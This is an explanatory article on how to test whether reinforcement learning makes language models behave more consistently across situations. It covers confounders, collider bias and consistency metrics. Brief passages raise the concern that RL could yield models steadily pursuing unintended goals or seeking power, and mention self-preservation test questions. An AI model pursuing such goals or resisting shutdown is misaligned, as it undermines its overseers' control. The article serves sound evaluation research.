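# Separating training method from capability when comparing how consistently AI models behave

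## Why comparing a base, a chat-tuned and an RL-trained model does not show what caused the difference

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, answer as an assistant and work through tasks with tools. Part of this later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, each attempt is scored with a reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One view is that models trained with RL behave more consistently across situations than models trained without it, and that the reason is long-horizon RL, which uses episodes of many dependent steps and rewards the outcome of the whole episode.

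The forum essay *power seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that pretraining and imitation make a model into a simulator, which continues a text in whatever character the text suggests, while RL rewards each action for what it contributed to the final result. The longer the episode, the more an action's later effects count, until an observer can model the system as pursuing one outcome. The essay offers no measurements. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), long-horizon work does reward stable responses to setbacks, but coherence also improves with scale and with training aimed directly at it, and current models still drift out of character over long sessions.

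People care about this because if a model pursues the same outcome even in untested situations, its behavior may be predictable from a goal. Such consistency is convenient if the goal is the intended one, but dangerous otherwise. If long training episodes produce this consistency, a developer who lengthens them changes how consistently the model pursues an outcome as well as how skilled it is.

### How developers make a current model

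*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from every stage of training. The first stage, pretraining, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the model language, knowledge and the ability to continue almost any kind of text. Mid-training keeps the same kind of objective but narrows the data, here to 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. A further stage on long documents raises the amount of text the model can read at once to about 65,000 tokens.

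A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text prediction but not yet trained to follow instructions or pursue rewards. The distinction can blur in practice, as with Olmo 3, whose mid-training mix deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning. Its base model has therefore already been trained on material that resembles later training data.

Next, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses or action sequences, from which it learns the form of an assistant's answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. This changes which of its possible answers the model tends to give. At this point the model is chat-tuned. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on its own attempts, rewarding those that pass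 an automatic check such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. This raises the share of attempts that pass. Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each of these three stages for the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

Some developers add RL on multi-step tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with SFT, followed by separate RL stages for reasoning, agentic tasks and general human-style alignment. A final step transfers skills between stages to limit what the model loses along the way. In agentic RL, the model calls a tool, receives the result and acts again. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts this with SFT, where the model imitates action sequences generated by another system. Agentic RL can change how a model acts on the consequences of its own earlier steps, including its mistakes.

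### Three kinds of consistency

Behavioral consistency is how far a model does the same thing, or shows the same disposition, across repeated runs, rewordings and different situations. Suppose a tester asks an AI office assistant with access to a company's systems to delete the customer records from 2019. If the tester makes the request twenty times in identical words and the assistant asks for confirmation every time, it is consistent across runs. If it also asks for confirmation when told to "clear out everything from 2019", it is consistent across rewordings. It is consistent across situations if it also asks before sending a large payment or emailing the whole customer list, tasks that share no wording with the deletion and resemble it only in being irreversible.

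The claim about long-horizon RL is about consistency across situations, but most studies measure consistency across repeated runs and rewordings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. It defined consistency as behaving the same way when the same task is run again, and treated paraphrased instructions as a matter of robustness, along with tool failures and reordered data fields. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) divides the subject in much the same way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) sampled each question at least 30 times and measured how much of a model's error came from variation between samples and how much came from repeating the same mistake.

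These results can't replace the missing measurement, because a model running with no sampling randomness may give the same answer to a prompt every time and still ask before deleting something but never before making a payment.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in three unlike situations: drone navigation, medical triage and financial investment. In each task the model first reported how risky the situation was and then chose an action, so the researchers could separate its estimate of danger from its readiness to accept it. Five of the six kept nearly the same place in the ranking from cautious to bold. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The paper's perfect agreement score excludes Grok 4, a large omission in a sample of six. Qwen3-Max's danger estimates varied widely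 between identical drone runs, with a standard deviation about half the mean, yet it held its rank across tasks, so run-to-run noise and a stable disposition can coexist. The study can't show which part of training produced the pattern because it tested only finished models, without their earlier checkpoints.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair include an irreversible step but are otherwise different. The score is the share of pairs in which the model either asks first in both situations or goes ahead in both. The numbers below are made up.

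| Model | Same choice in both situations | Tasks done correctly | Pretraining data up to | Context length | Response budget | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52% | 31% | 2023 | 8,000 tokens | 500 tokens | none |
| Chat-tuned | 68% | 54% | 2024 | 32,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | chat template |
| RL-trained | 86% | 79% | 2026 | 200,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens | tools, memory, retries |

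Consistency rises from the base model to the chat-tuned model to the RL-trained model, but the models also differ in other ways. At least seven things could explain the rise: competence, pretraining, elicitation, context and scaffold, less random output, familiarity with the test format, and RL itself. Several of the explanations other than RL are confounders, because they affect both the training a model got and its consistency. For instance, a developer's newer models tend to get both more RL and better pretraining data.

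The most obvious alternative explanation is that the models differ in capability. A model that often fails to notice that a step is irreversible will ask first in one situation and not in another, whatever its disposition, while a model that understands both tasks can at least treat them alike. The evidence that more capable models are more consistent is mixed, though. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had produced only small gains in reliability. Within one model family, Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made less erratic errors on easy questions, but that errors on the hardest questions stayed as erratic or became more so. Both findings concern repeated runs or small changes to a task, so they don't show how capability affects consistency across situations. RL may also increase consistency by increasing capability, which would make capability a mediator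 of the training's effect.

The three models also had different pretraining, which can determine whether an identical RL stage carries over to new settings. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) showed this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models trained from scratch on synthetic arithmetic. The problems shared an underlying structure but had different surface stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. RL used the same mixture of two contexts every time. When the rarer context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer to it. At 1%, RL transferred even to the hardest problems. The models had only 100 million parameters, and the study measured problem solving rather than dispositions. Still, anyone who compared two of these models after RL and ignored their pretraining would have wrongly attributed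 the difference to RL. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites a related result for larger systems, in which different base models showed different amounts of checking and backtracking after RL.

Elicitation is the prompting and sampling procedure a tester uses to get a behavior from a model. A base model needs text to continue, often with worked examples, while a chat-tuned model is trained to respond to a template that marks who is speaking. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing the prompt template improved scores more than RL did. The response budget also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made errors somewhat less erratic. But among answers to the same question, those that happened to run longer than the median had more erratic errors, and this effect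 was much larger.

Context length and scaffold are easy to confuse with the length of a task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, separate three properties:

- Horizon belongs to the task. It is the number of dependent steps the task requires.
- Context length belongs to the model. It is the number of tokens the model can read at once.
- Persistent memory belongs to the system. It is whether information from one step or session remains available in a later one.

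Task length, context size and memory between sessions can each vary without the others. Software that keeps summarizing earlier work can let a model complete a long task with a short context. A system with a very large context may start every session with no memory of earlier ones, and one that stores a user's preferences may never face a long task. The scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, retries and context management. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, so the score in the last row of the table could be partly due to the scaffold, which training did not change.

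Logs don't reliably show the cause either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty, so a long log may reflect errors rather than a task that needs many steps. They also found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter had stopped the agents and the scaffold then output a final answer that no agent had produced. A tester who scored only final answers would have attributed those answers to the model.

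Less random output alone could produce the whole consistency column of the table. A model that asks first 60% of the time, regardless of the situation, makes the same choice in 52% of pairs. At 80% it scores 68%, and at 92.5% it scores 86%. The preference is the same in all three cases, with less noise around it each time. Models do have narrow output. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), on scenarios that split human respondents about evenly, repeated answers from one model agreed more than 91% of the time, and ten models from different families agreed with one another more than 83% of the time. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work in which rewarding successful attempts improved a model's single best answer but often collapsed the spread of its answers. If that happened here, RL would have caused the higher score by narrowing the output,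 with no goal involved.

The form of the test can also produce consistency. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 instruction-tuned models. Such questionnaires include items like "I worry about things" and opposites like "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas a respondent with a habit of agreeing accepts both. On the personality test, response habits of this sort accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, so their answers were perfectly consistent but did not measure personality. These habits were weaker in proprietary models, so their strength can differ between the models in a comparison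 like the one above. Newer models may also have seen the test questions during training, since mid-training data sometimes contain evaluation questions, or they may have been trained to respond identically to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue, a practice that *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* describes.

### RL is not the same as long-horizon RL

A comparison that ruled out the other six explanations would support the claim that RL raised consistency, but not the claim that the longer training horizon was the reason. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in horizon by episode length, T. In conventional RL on language models, the episode ends after one response, so T = 1, and training maximizes the expected reward of that response, E[r(a)]. In agentic RL, T is greater than 1, and training maximizes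 the expected sum over the episode, E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number a little below 1, discounts later rewards. The argument about consequences relies on early actions getting credit for making later ones possible, and only the sum gives them that credit.

A model can therefore have had plenty of RL but no long-horizon RL. According to *Agent-R1* (2025), developers built the recipes for RLVR and for RL from human feedback largely around single responses or short reasoning traces. A model may write 30,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem, and each line may depend on the one before, but T is still 1 by the survey's definition because no tool or environment responds in between. Olmo 3's reasoning model got its RLVR on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. One variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, went straight from the base model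 to RLVR, without SFT or DPO. GLM-5 had separate reasoning RL and agentic RL stages. All three models could appear in the bottom row of the table under the same label.

Models built for long tasks present the opposite problem, because their developers change many things at once for the same purpose. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose architecture, pretraining, post-training, data and RL infrastructure were designed together to support long-horizon agents, so comparing it with a chat-tuned model would vary all five. Several things can also change within the RL stage. *power seeking agents will likely be developed* distinguishes the share of computing power used for RL, the length of the RL tasks, and how much general problem-solving those tasks demand. A developer who moves from mathematics problems to day-long software projects will probably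 increase all three. To attribute a difference in behavior to the task horizon, a tester needs models that share a starting point, received the same amount of RL on comparably varied tasks, and differ in how many dependent steps separate the first action from the reward.

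## Deciding which effect of training is to be measured

The RL-trained model in a comparison is usually also the most capable one. Some of the difference in capability comes from pretraining, and a tester should control for that part because it has nothing to do with RL. But RL also raises capability, which may make a model more consistent, so controlling for that part removes some of RL's effect. Comparing only models with equal benchmark scores doesn't separate the two parts, because a score reflects both. The tester therefore has to decide which effect to measure before deciding what to hold equal.

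### The causal diagram

A causal diagram is a drawing in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Here it needs four variables (pretraining quality, RL, capability and consistency) and five arrows:

- Pretraining quality affects capability. A better-pretrained model is more likely to recognize that a payment and a deletion are both irreversible.
- Pretraining quality also affects consistency in ways that capability tests miss, for instance by giving the model more settled habits.
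- RL affects capability.
- RL affects consistency directly, perhaps by rewarding the pursuit of one outcome or by narrowing the model's output.
- Capability affects consistency.

Capability is a mediator in this diagram because part of RL's effect on consistency passes through it. It is also a collider, which means that arrows from two causes, RL and pretraining quality, point into it. Its role as a collider leads to the wrong answer in the worked example below.

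Among publicly released models, those with more RL also tend to have better pretraining. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues discuss a similar problem in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026). Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. This could be due to better architectures, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data toward benchmark tasks. Release date therefore confounds comparisons of RL as well as of architecture.

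### Four questions about the same training stage

König and colleagues define the effect of a change in training relative to a recipe, meaning every controllable part of the training, including the random seeds:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe, a is the change and y is the outcome, such as a consistency score. The outcome is y(a) with the change and y(∅) without it. E is the average over the remaining random variation. In the ideal experiment, a developer would train many models with the change and many without it, then compare the averages.

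To use the formula, the tester has to specify what "without it" means. *Compared to What?* (2026) raises the same issue for prompts. A researcher who changes a patient's gender in a medical question also has to change the wording, so the effect of gender alone isn't uniquely defined until the researcher specifies the comparison. An RL stage likewise changes several things at once, adding a reward, new tasks, more computing power and often practice with tools. The question "what does RL do to consistency?" can therefore mean at least four different things.

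**The total effect of RL** is how much consistency changes, by any route, when a developer adds the RL stage to this recipe. It includes any gain in consistency that comes only from the model becoming more competent. A developer deciding whether to add the stage would want to know this effect, as would a safety team that has to predict how the resulting model will behave.

The **direct effect** of RL is how much consistency would change if the developer added RL but capability stayed the same. Someone testing the argument that reward turns a simulator into a system with one goal would measure this effect, because in that argument the reward causes the change, not the gain in capability.

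Comparing a model trained with RL to one trained by SFT on comparable tasks and action sequences measures **the effect of RL rather than imitation**. Developers need this comparison if they could collect demonstrations instead of running RL, as do researchers who suspect that any training on multi-step tasks would have had the same result.

**Does lengthening the episodes change consistency if the amount of RL stays the same?** A developer planning to move from short exercises to day-long software projects would ask this. Of the four questions, only this one tests the claim about long-horizon RL.

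Three of these questions fit the formula once the tester has named the change and the alternative. The question about the direct effect doesn't, because capability isn't part of a recipe. A developer can add or drop an RL stage but can't set capability to a chosen value without changing anything else. The tester can only measure capability afterwards and try to estimate how much of the effect passed through it.

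### A worked example

Let R be 1 for a model with RL and 0 for a model without it. Let U be pretraining quality, which the tester cannot measure. C is capability and K is consistency. Suppose that

C = R + U

K = 0.5C + 0.2R + 0.6U

In this invented example with arbitrary units, RL raises capability by 1, and each unit of capability raises consistency by 0.5, so RL adds 0.5 to consistency through capability. It adds another 0.2 directly. The total effect of RL on consistency is therefore 0.7, of which 0.2 is the direct effect.

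Now suppose a tester compares models of equal capability. The first equation gives U = C − R, and substituting this into the equation for K gives

K = 0.5C + 0.2R + 0.6(C − R) = 1.1C − 0.4R

At any fixed level of capability, the models with RL score 0.4 lower. The tester would report that RL makes models less consistent, even though RL increases consistency by both routes in this example.

Four models show where the error comes from:

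| Model | R | U | C | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker pretraining, no RL | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Weaker pretraining, with RL | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Stronger pretraining, no RL | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Stronger pretraining, with RL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.9 |

Of the two models with a capability of 2, one reached that level through pretraining alone and the other needed RL. Whenever a tester matches a model with RL to one without it on C, the pretraining of the model with RL must have been exactly one unit weaker. The weaker pretraining lowers its consistency by 0.6, more than the 0.2 that RL adds directly.

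Comparing two models trained from the same base gives the right total effect. The difference is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 with weaker pretraining and 2.9 − 2.2 = 0.7 with stronger pretraining. The tester doesn't need to know U, because it is the same for both models and cancels out.

Ignoring capability doesn't help if the base models differ. Comparing the best model with RL to the worst model without it gives 2.9 − 1.1 = 1.8, more than twice the true effect. RL can therefore look very helpful or harmful, depending on which two of the four models the tester compares.

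Shimokawa derives a general version of this calculation for linear models in *A Unified Graphical Criterion* (2025). When an analysis adjusts for a variable that the treatment changed, and nothing else confounds the treatment, the resulting coefficient equals the total effect, minus the part that passes through the adjusted variable, plus a bias. In the example this is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4. People who adjust for capability usually intend to subtract the 0.5, but the adjustment also introduces the −0.6, which comes from the hidden difference in pretraining.

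### Why adjusting for a result of training misleads

Statisticians call a variable post-treatment if its value arises after the treatment, as a model's capability does after RL. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing treated and untreated cases with the same value of such a variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves the variable unchanged. For capability, this means that a model would have to be equally capable with and without RL, which is implausible because RL is meant to raise capability.

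Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. According to *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026), if a post-treatment variable shares a cause with the outcome, comparing groups at equal values of that variable will generally show an association between treatment and outcome, even in a randomized trial where the treatment has no effect on anyone's outcome. Suppose a laboratory assigned RL to its base models by coin flip. The two groups would, on average, have equally good pretraining, but selecting pairs with equal capability would make the quality of pretraining unequal again.

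Epidemiologists ran into this problem with smoking and birthweight. Among babies with low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked had a lower death rate than those whose mothers didn't, so smoking seemed to protect them. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* sets out the likely reason. Smoking is one cause of low birthweight, and malnutrition and birth defects are others. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking probably explains the weight, but if she didn't, the cause must be something else, which may be much more dangerous. Matching on birthweight therefore compares babies with different hidden problems, just as matching on capability compares models with different pretraining.

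The −0.4 doesn't measure any other useful effect either. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, point out that estimates with this bias don't reflect a causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced them. In the example, no developer could lower the consistency of any of the four models by 0.4 through RL.

Matching models on a benchmark score instead of capability itself leads to the same problem. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias to include controlling for a proxy that descends from the intermediate variable, and a benchmark score is such a proxy.

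It matters whether someone selects cases that already have a property or gives cases that property. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) compares the two by sampling training texts from simple random string generators and training a language model on each text. In one condition, it keeps the texts that happen to have a certain property, so the property is linked to the kind of generator that produced the text. In the other, it imposes the property by intervention. A tester who picks models of equal capability from a leaderboard is selecting cases, as in the first condition.

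### How large the error is likely to be

A reversed sign is an extreme result, and there is evidence that it needs strong hidden causes. *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* examined why obesity sometimes appears protective among people who are already ill, and found that collider bias could not fully explain the pattern. For the bias to reverse an effect, either the true effect must be small or an unmeasured cause must act very strongly on both the mediator and the outcome. Researchers would be unlikely to overlook a cause that strong.

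The worked example becomes less extreme if capability also varies for reasons unrelated to pretraining quality or consistency, such as luck in a training run. Let λ be the share of the variation in capability, among models with the same RL status, that comes from pretraining quality. If RL status is unrelated to both sources of variation, a linear regression that adjusts for capability gives RL a coefficient of 0.2 − 0.6λ. With λ = 1 this is −0.4, as before, and the sign reverses whenever λ is above one third. The coefficient is largest at λ = 0, where it is 0.2, still below the total effect of 0.7.

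The reassurance from epidemiology seems weaker here. Testers know that pretraining quality strongly affects capability, but they may not be able to measure it. König and colleagues note that developers often leave out details such as the pretraining data mix even when they publish a model's weights.

A tester may also select on capability unintentionally. König and colleagues describe evidence that some laboratories test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Suppose the developers of the four models above release only those with a capability of at least 2, which excludes the model with weaker pretraining and no RL. The two models with RL have an average consistency of 2.35 and the remaining model without RL has 2.2, so the apparent effect of RL is 0.15, compared with 0.7 when all four models are included.

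### What each question needs

Measuring the total effect requires two copies of the same checkpoint, one trained with the RL stage and one without it. The tester reports the difference in consistency without adjusting for capability. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that causal analysis of capabilities depends on carefully controlling for the base model, which it treats as a common confounder of benchmark scores.

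Two models from the same family do not necessarily make a matched comparison. *When Does Pre-Trained Capacity Help Causal Learning?* (2026) compares two systems from a common family but says that the contrast is not a matched experiment, because the dataset, architecture, type of output, supervision and training procedure all differ. Even when models share a base, the result is established only for that base. The 0.7 in the worked example is constant only because the equations make it so, whereas the arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue showed that identical RL can transfer or fail to transfer depending on pretraining.

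Testers without a shared checkpoint may instead compare how much two model families changed over time when only one received RL. Economists call this difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) shows that a variable changed by the treatment can bias the estimate whether the analyst controls for it or leaves it out. Controlling for capability is justified only if RL did not affect it, and leaving it out is justified only if capability would not have affected how consistency developed without RL. Neither assumption is plausible for language models.

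Variables from the training run can still make comparisons more precise. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) generally advises against controlling for post-treatment variables, but allows that it sometimes does no harm and reduces variance. Huang tests one way of doing this in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026), a workshop paper based on 450 training runs of image classifiers. Early training statistics, such as the error on held-out images a third of the way through, partly predict a run's final accuracy. Using these statistics in one regression for both models could remove part of the real difference between them, since their early statistics may differ because they train differently. Huang therefore adjusts each model only with logs from its own runs and keeps the raw difference as the estimate, so only the uncertainty around it changes. With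 50 runs per model, the confidence interval narrowed by 1.9% to 8.8% in eight of nine comparisons, but with 10 runs per model it widened in all nine. A language-model study with only a few RL runs would probably gain nothing from this adjustment.

Estimating the direct effect of RL on consistency requires measuring the mediator, capability, and using a shared starting model, but even that isn't sufficient. In the pair with weaker pretraining, RL raises capability by 1 and consistency by 0.7, and those two numbers alone are compatible with any split between the direct effect and the indirect effect through capability. The two models without RL don't isolate the effect of capability either. They differ by 1 in capability and 1.1 in consistency, but the 1.1 includes the separate effect of pretraining, so subtracting it from 0.7 gives −0.4 again instead of the direct effect.

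One way to separate the two effects is to train a third copy of the same base by some other method until its capability also rises by 1. If that method affects consistency only through capability, the third copy's consistency rises by 0.5, and the remaining 0.2 of RL's effect is direct. This is a strong assumption, since SFT or any other substitute may also affect consistency directly. If the capability measure misses some of the skill that RL added, the consistency due to that skill will also look like a direct effect. A direct effect is therefore much harder to establish than a total effect, and a paper that claims a direct effect should state its assumptions about the other causes of capability.

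Comparing RL with imitation requires a replacement arm, which is a copy of the same starting model trained with SFT on comparable data instead of RL. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) shows why public models can't fill this role. Across ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, measures of the models' internal workings changed in different directions, and comparing the pairs could not identify which part of the later training was responsible. The study's controlled experiments kept the base model, data construction method, test items and target behavior the same, and varied SFT and reward optimization separately.

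Measuring the effect of longer episodes requires a horizon arm, in which copies of one model get the same amount of RL on episodes of different lengths. To find out what a developer would get by lengthening the episodes, the tester should not adjust for capability, just as with the total effect of RL. But longer episodes will probably also make a model better at long tasks. Someone who claims that they make it pursue an outcome more consistently for reasons other than this gain in skill is claiming a direct effect of horizon, and needs both a horizon arm and a credible way to separate out capability.

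## Choosing a consistency measure that does not simply track accuracy

Testers measure any effect of training on consistency as a difference in some consistency score. Most available scores compare repeated runs of the same task, and many rise with accuracy even if nothing else about the model changes. On such a score, an RL stage that only taught a model to solve more tasks would also seem to have made it more consistent.

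### Why agreement rises with accuracy

Suppose a model solves every task in a test with probability p, and the tester runs each task twice. Both runs succeed with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)², so the two runs agree with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

If a model solves each task 60% of the time, two independent runs of the same task will agree, meaning both succeed or both fail, with probability 0.52. For a model that solves each task 90% of the time, agreement is 0.82. The second model's agreement is higher only because it fails less often, so fewer pairs of runs contain one success and one failure. A model that solves each task 10% of the time also has an agreement of 0.82, because it nearly always fails.

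Real tasks differ in difficulty. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model solves task i, p̄ the average of these probabilities, and Var(pᵢ) their variance across tasks. Averaging the formula over tasks gives

A = 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄) + 2Var(pᵢ)

The part without the variance, A₀ = 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄), depends only on overall accuracy. It is the agreement a tester would get by comparing runs of two different tasks picked at random. To correct for it, the tester takes the agreement above this chance level and divides it by the most that was possible:

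κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀) = Var(pᵢ) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

κ is 0 if the model has the same chance of success on every task. It is 1 if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. Three invented models show how it differs from plain agreement:

| Chance of solving each task | Accuracy | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every task | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 1.0 on half the tasks, 0.2 on the other half | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
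| 0.9 on every task | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 |

The first two models are equally accurate, but a user can predict which tasks will succeed with the second model and not with the first. Plain agreement gives the third model almost the same score as the second, purely because of the third model's accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of different models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models agree often because both are usually right, so their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies alone. It also takes account of whether the models choose the same wrong answer, which pass/fail scoring ignores.

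κ works badly near the ceiling. Take 100 tasks and two models with an accuracy of 99%. One solves each task 99% of the time, which gives an agreement of 0.98 and a κ of 0. The other solves 99 tasks every time and never solves the last one, so its agreement and its κ are both 1. The two models behave almost identically, yet they sit at opposite ends of the κ scale. For a model that solves everything, κ is zero divided by zero. If one of the models in a comparison is close to 100%, the tester needs harder tasks.

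Adding some trivial tasks and some impossible ones spreads out the pᵢ and raises κ for any model, so κ values from different benchmarks aren't comparable. Capability can also affect κ on a fixed set of tasks, because a different share of them may be trivial for a more capable model, which changes the spread. The correction in κ removes only the part of agreement that follows from average accuracy.

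Using few runs per task creates another error. If the tester estimates each pᵢ from five runs, the estimates will differ between tasks by chance alone. Even if the true probability is 0.6 for every task, the estimated κ will be about 0.2 instead of 0. Computing A only from pairs of different runs, and then correcting it, avoids most of this problem.

### Outcome consistency in agent benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency, a version of agreement. They ran each task five times, computed (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results over tasks. The score is 1 if all runs of a task end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. Expanding the square gives 2A − 1, where A is agreement, so the score varies with accuracy just as agreement does, although they describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. If an agent's success rate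 on every task rose from 20% to 80%, its score would be 0.36 at both ends and 0 when the rate was 50%.

The published scores have the U-shape that this arithmetic predicts. In the results table on the website of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The lowest consistency is 0.55, for an agent with 50.3% accuracy, and the highest is 0.87, for one with 79.0%. An agent with 71.1% accuracy has a consistency of 0.71, lower than that of the least accurate agent. Converting these two agents' scores to κ gives about 0.65 for the more accurate one and 0.64 for the other, so the gap nearly disappears. The conversion is rough because it treats each row of the table as a single pool of tasks, and having only five runs per task inflates both values.

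Anyone who cites this metric should also check which version of the paper the numbers come from. The preprint divided an estimate of each task's variance by the largest variance possible at that success rate. The estimate was too large by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs, or 1.25 for five. As Princeton explains in its correction, the formula therefore gave a negative number for every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, and the code clipped that number to zero. The preprint's score was in effect the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. That share is 59% for tasks with a success probability of 0.9 and 9% for tasks at 0.6, so the preprint's score depended on accuracy even more steeply than the corrected score does.

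The other consistency metrics in the study compare how the agent worked, not whether it succeeded:

- Distributional trajectory consistency compares how often the agent used each type of action in different runs.
- Sequential trajectory consistency compares the order of the actions, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run into another.
- Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs, counting only the successful ones.

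Agents were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Their use of resources also varied widely on the GAIA benchmark.

GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The analysis used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. The 15 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in 2024 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and how well the agent's stated confidence predicted success, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

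Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which would make their runs differ more. Reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem before answering, were more reliable on average, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. This is the closest the study comes to comparing training methods, and the sampling settings make it hard to interpret. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero where they could. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings, which may explain some of the variation between their runs.

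The robustness metrics have a different weakness as measures of consistency. Prompt robustness is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, an agent solves only tasks 1 to 50 with the original wording and only tasks 51 to 100 with the paraphrase. Its prompt robustness is 1, although the paraphrase changed the outcome of every task. To find out whether rewording changes behavior, a tester has to compare outcomes task by task.

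### Error-incoherence

Another approach looks only at a model's errors and measures how far they repeat. Hägele and colleagues start from a standard result in statistics. Average a model's answers to a question over many samples. The distance between this average and the correct answer is the bias, and the spread of the samples around the average is the variance. Then

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its average answer is correct and all its error comes from scatter around that average. The researchers wanted to know whether the failures of advanced AI would look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which would show up as bias, or like accidents, which would show up as variance.

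This ratio also depends on accuracy, in a way that is easy to work out for pass/fail tasks. If the model solves a task with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. Over many tasks, the ratio becomes

error-incoherence = p̄(1 − κ)

In the earlier example, a model goes from solving every task 60% of the time to solving every task 90% of the time. Its agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.82, so it seems to become more consistent. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so its errors seem to become less consistent. Its κ stays at 0. Two studies of the same RL stage could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they used different scores, even though only accuracy changed.

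The formula applies directly to the study's coding tasks, which unit tests score as pass or fail. It doesn't hold exactly for multiple-choice questions, because the main measure for those uses a logarithmic distance between probabilities. The researchers found the same overall pattern with other distances.

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with reasoning switched on for Sonnet 4 and Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, coding tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software, and questions about safety-related behavior such as self-preservation. Each GPQA and MMLU question was sampled 30 times, three times with each of 10 different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance on these questions therefore includes sensitivity to the examples as well as randomness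 in sampling.

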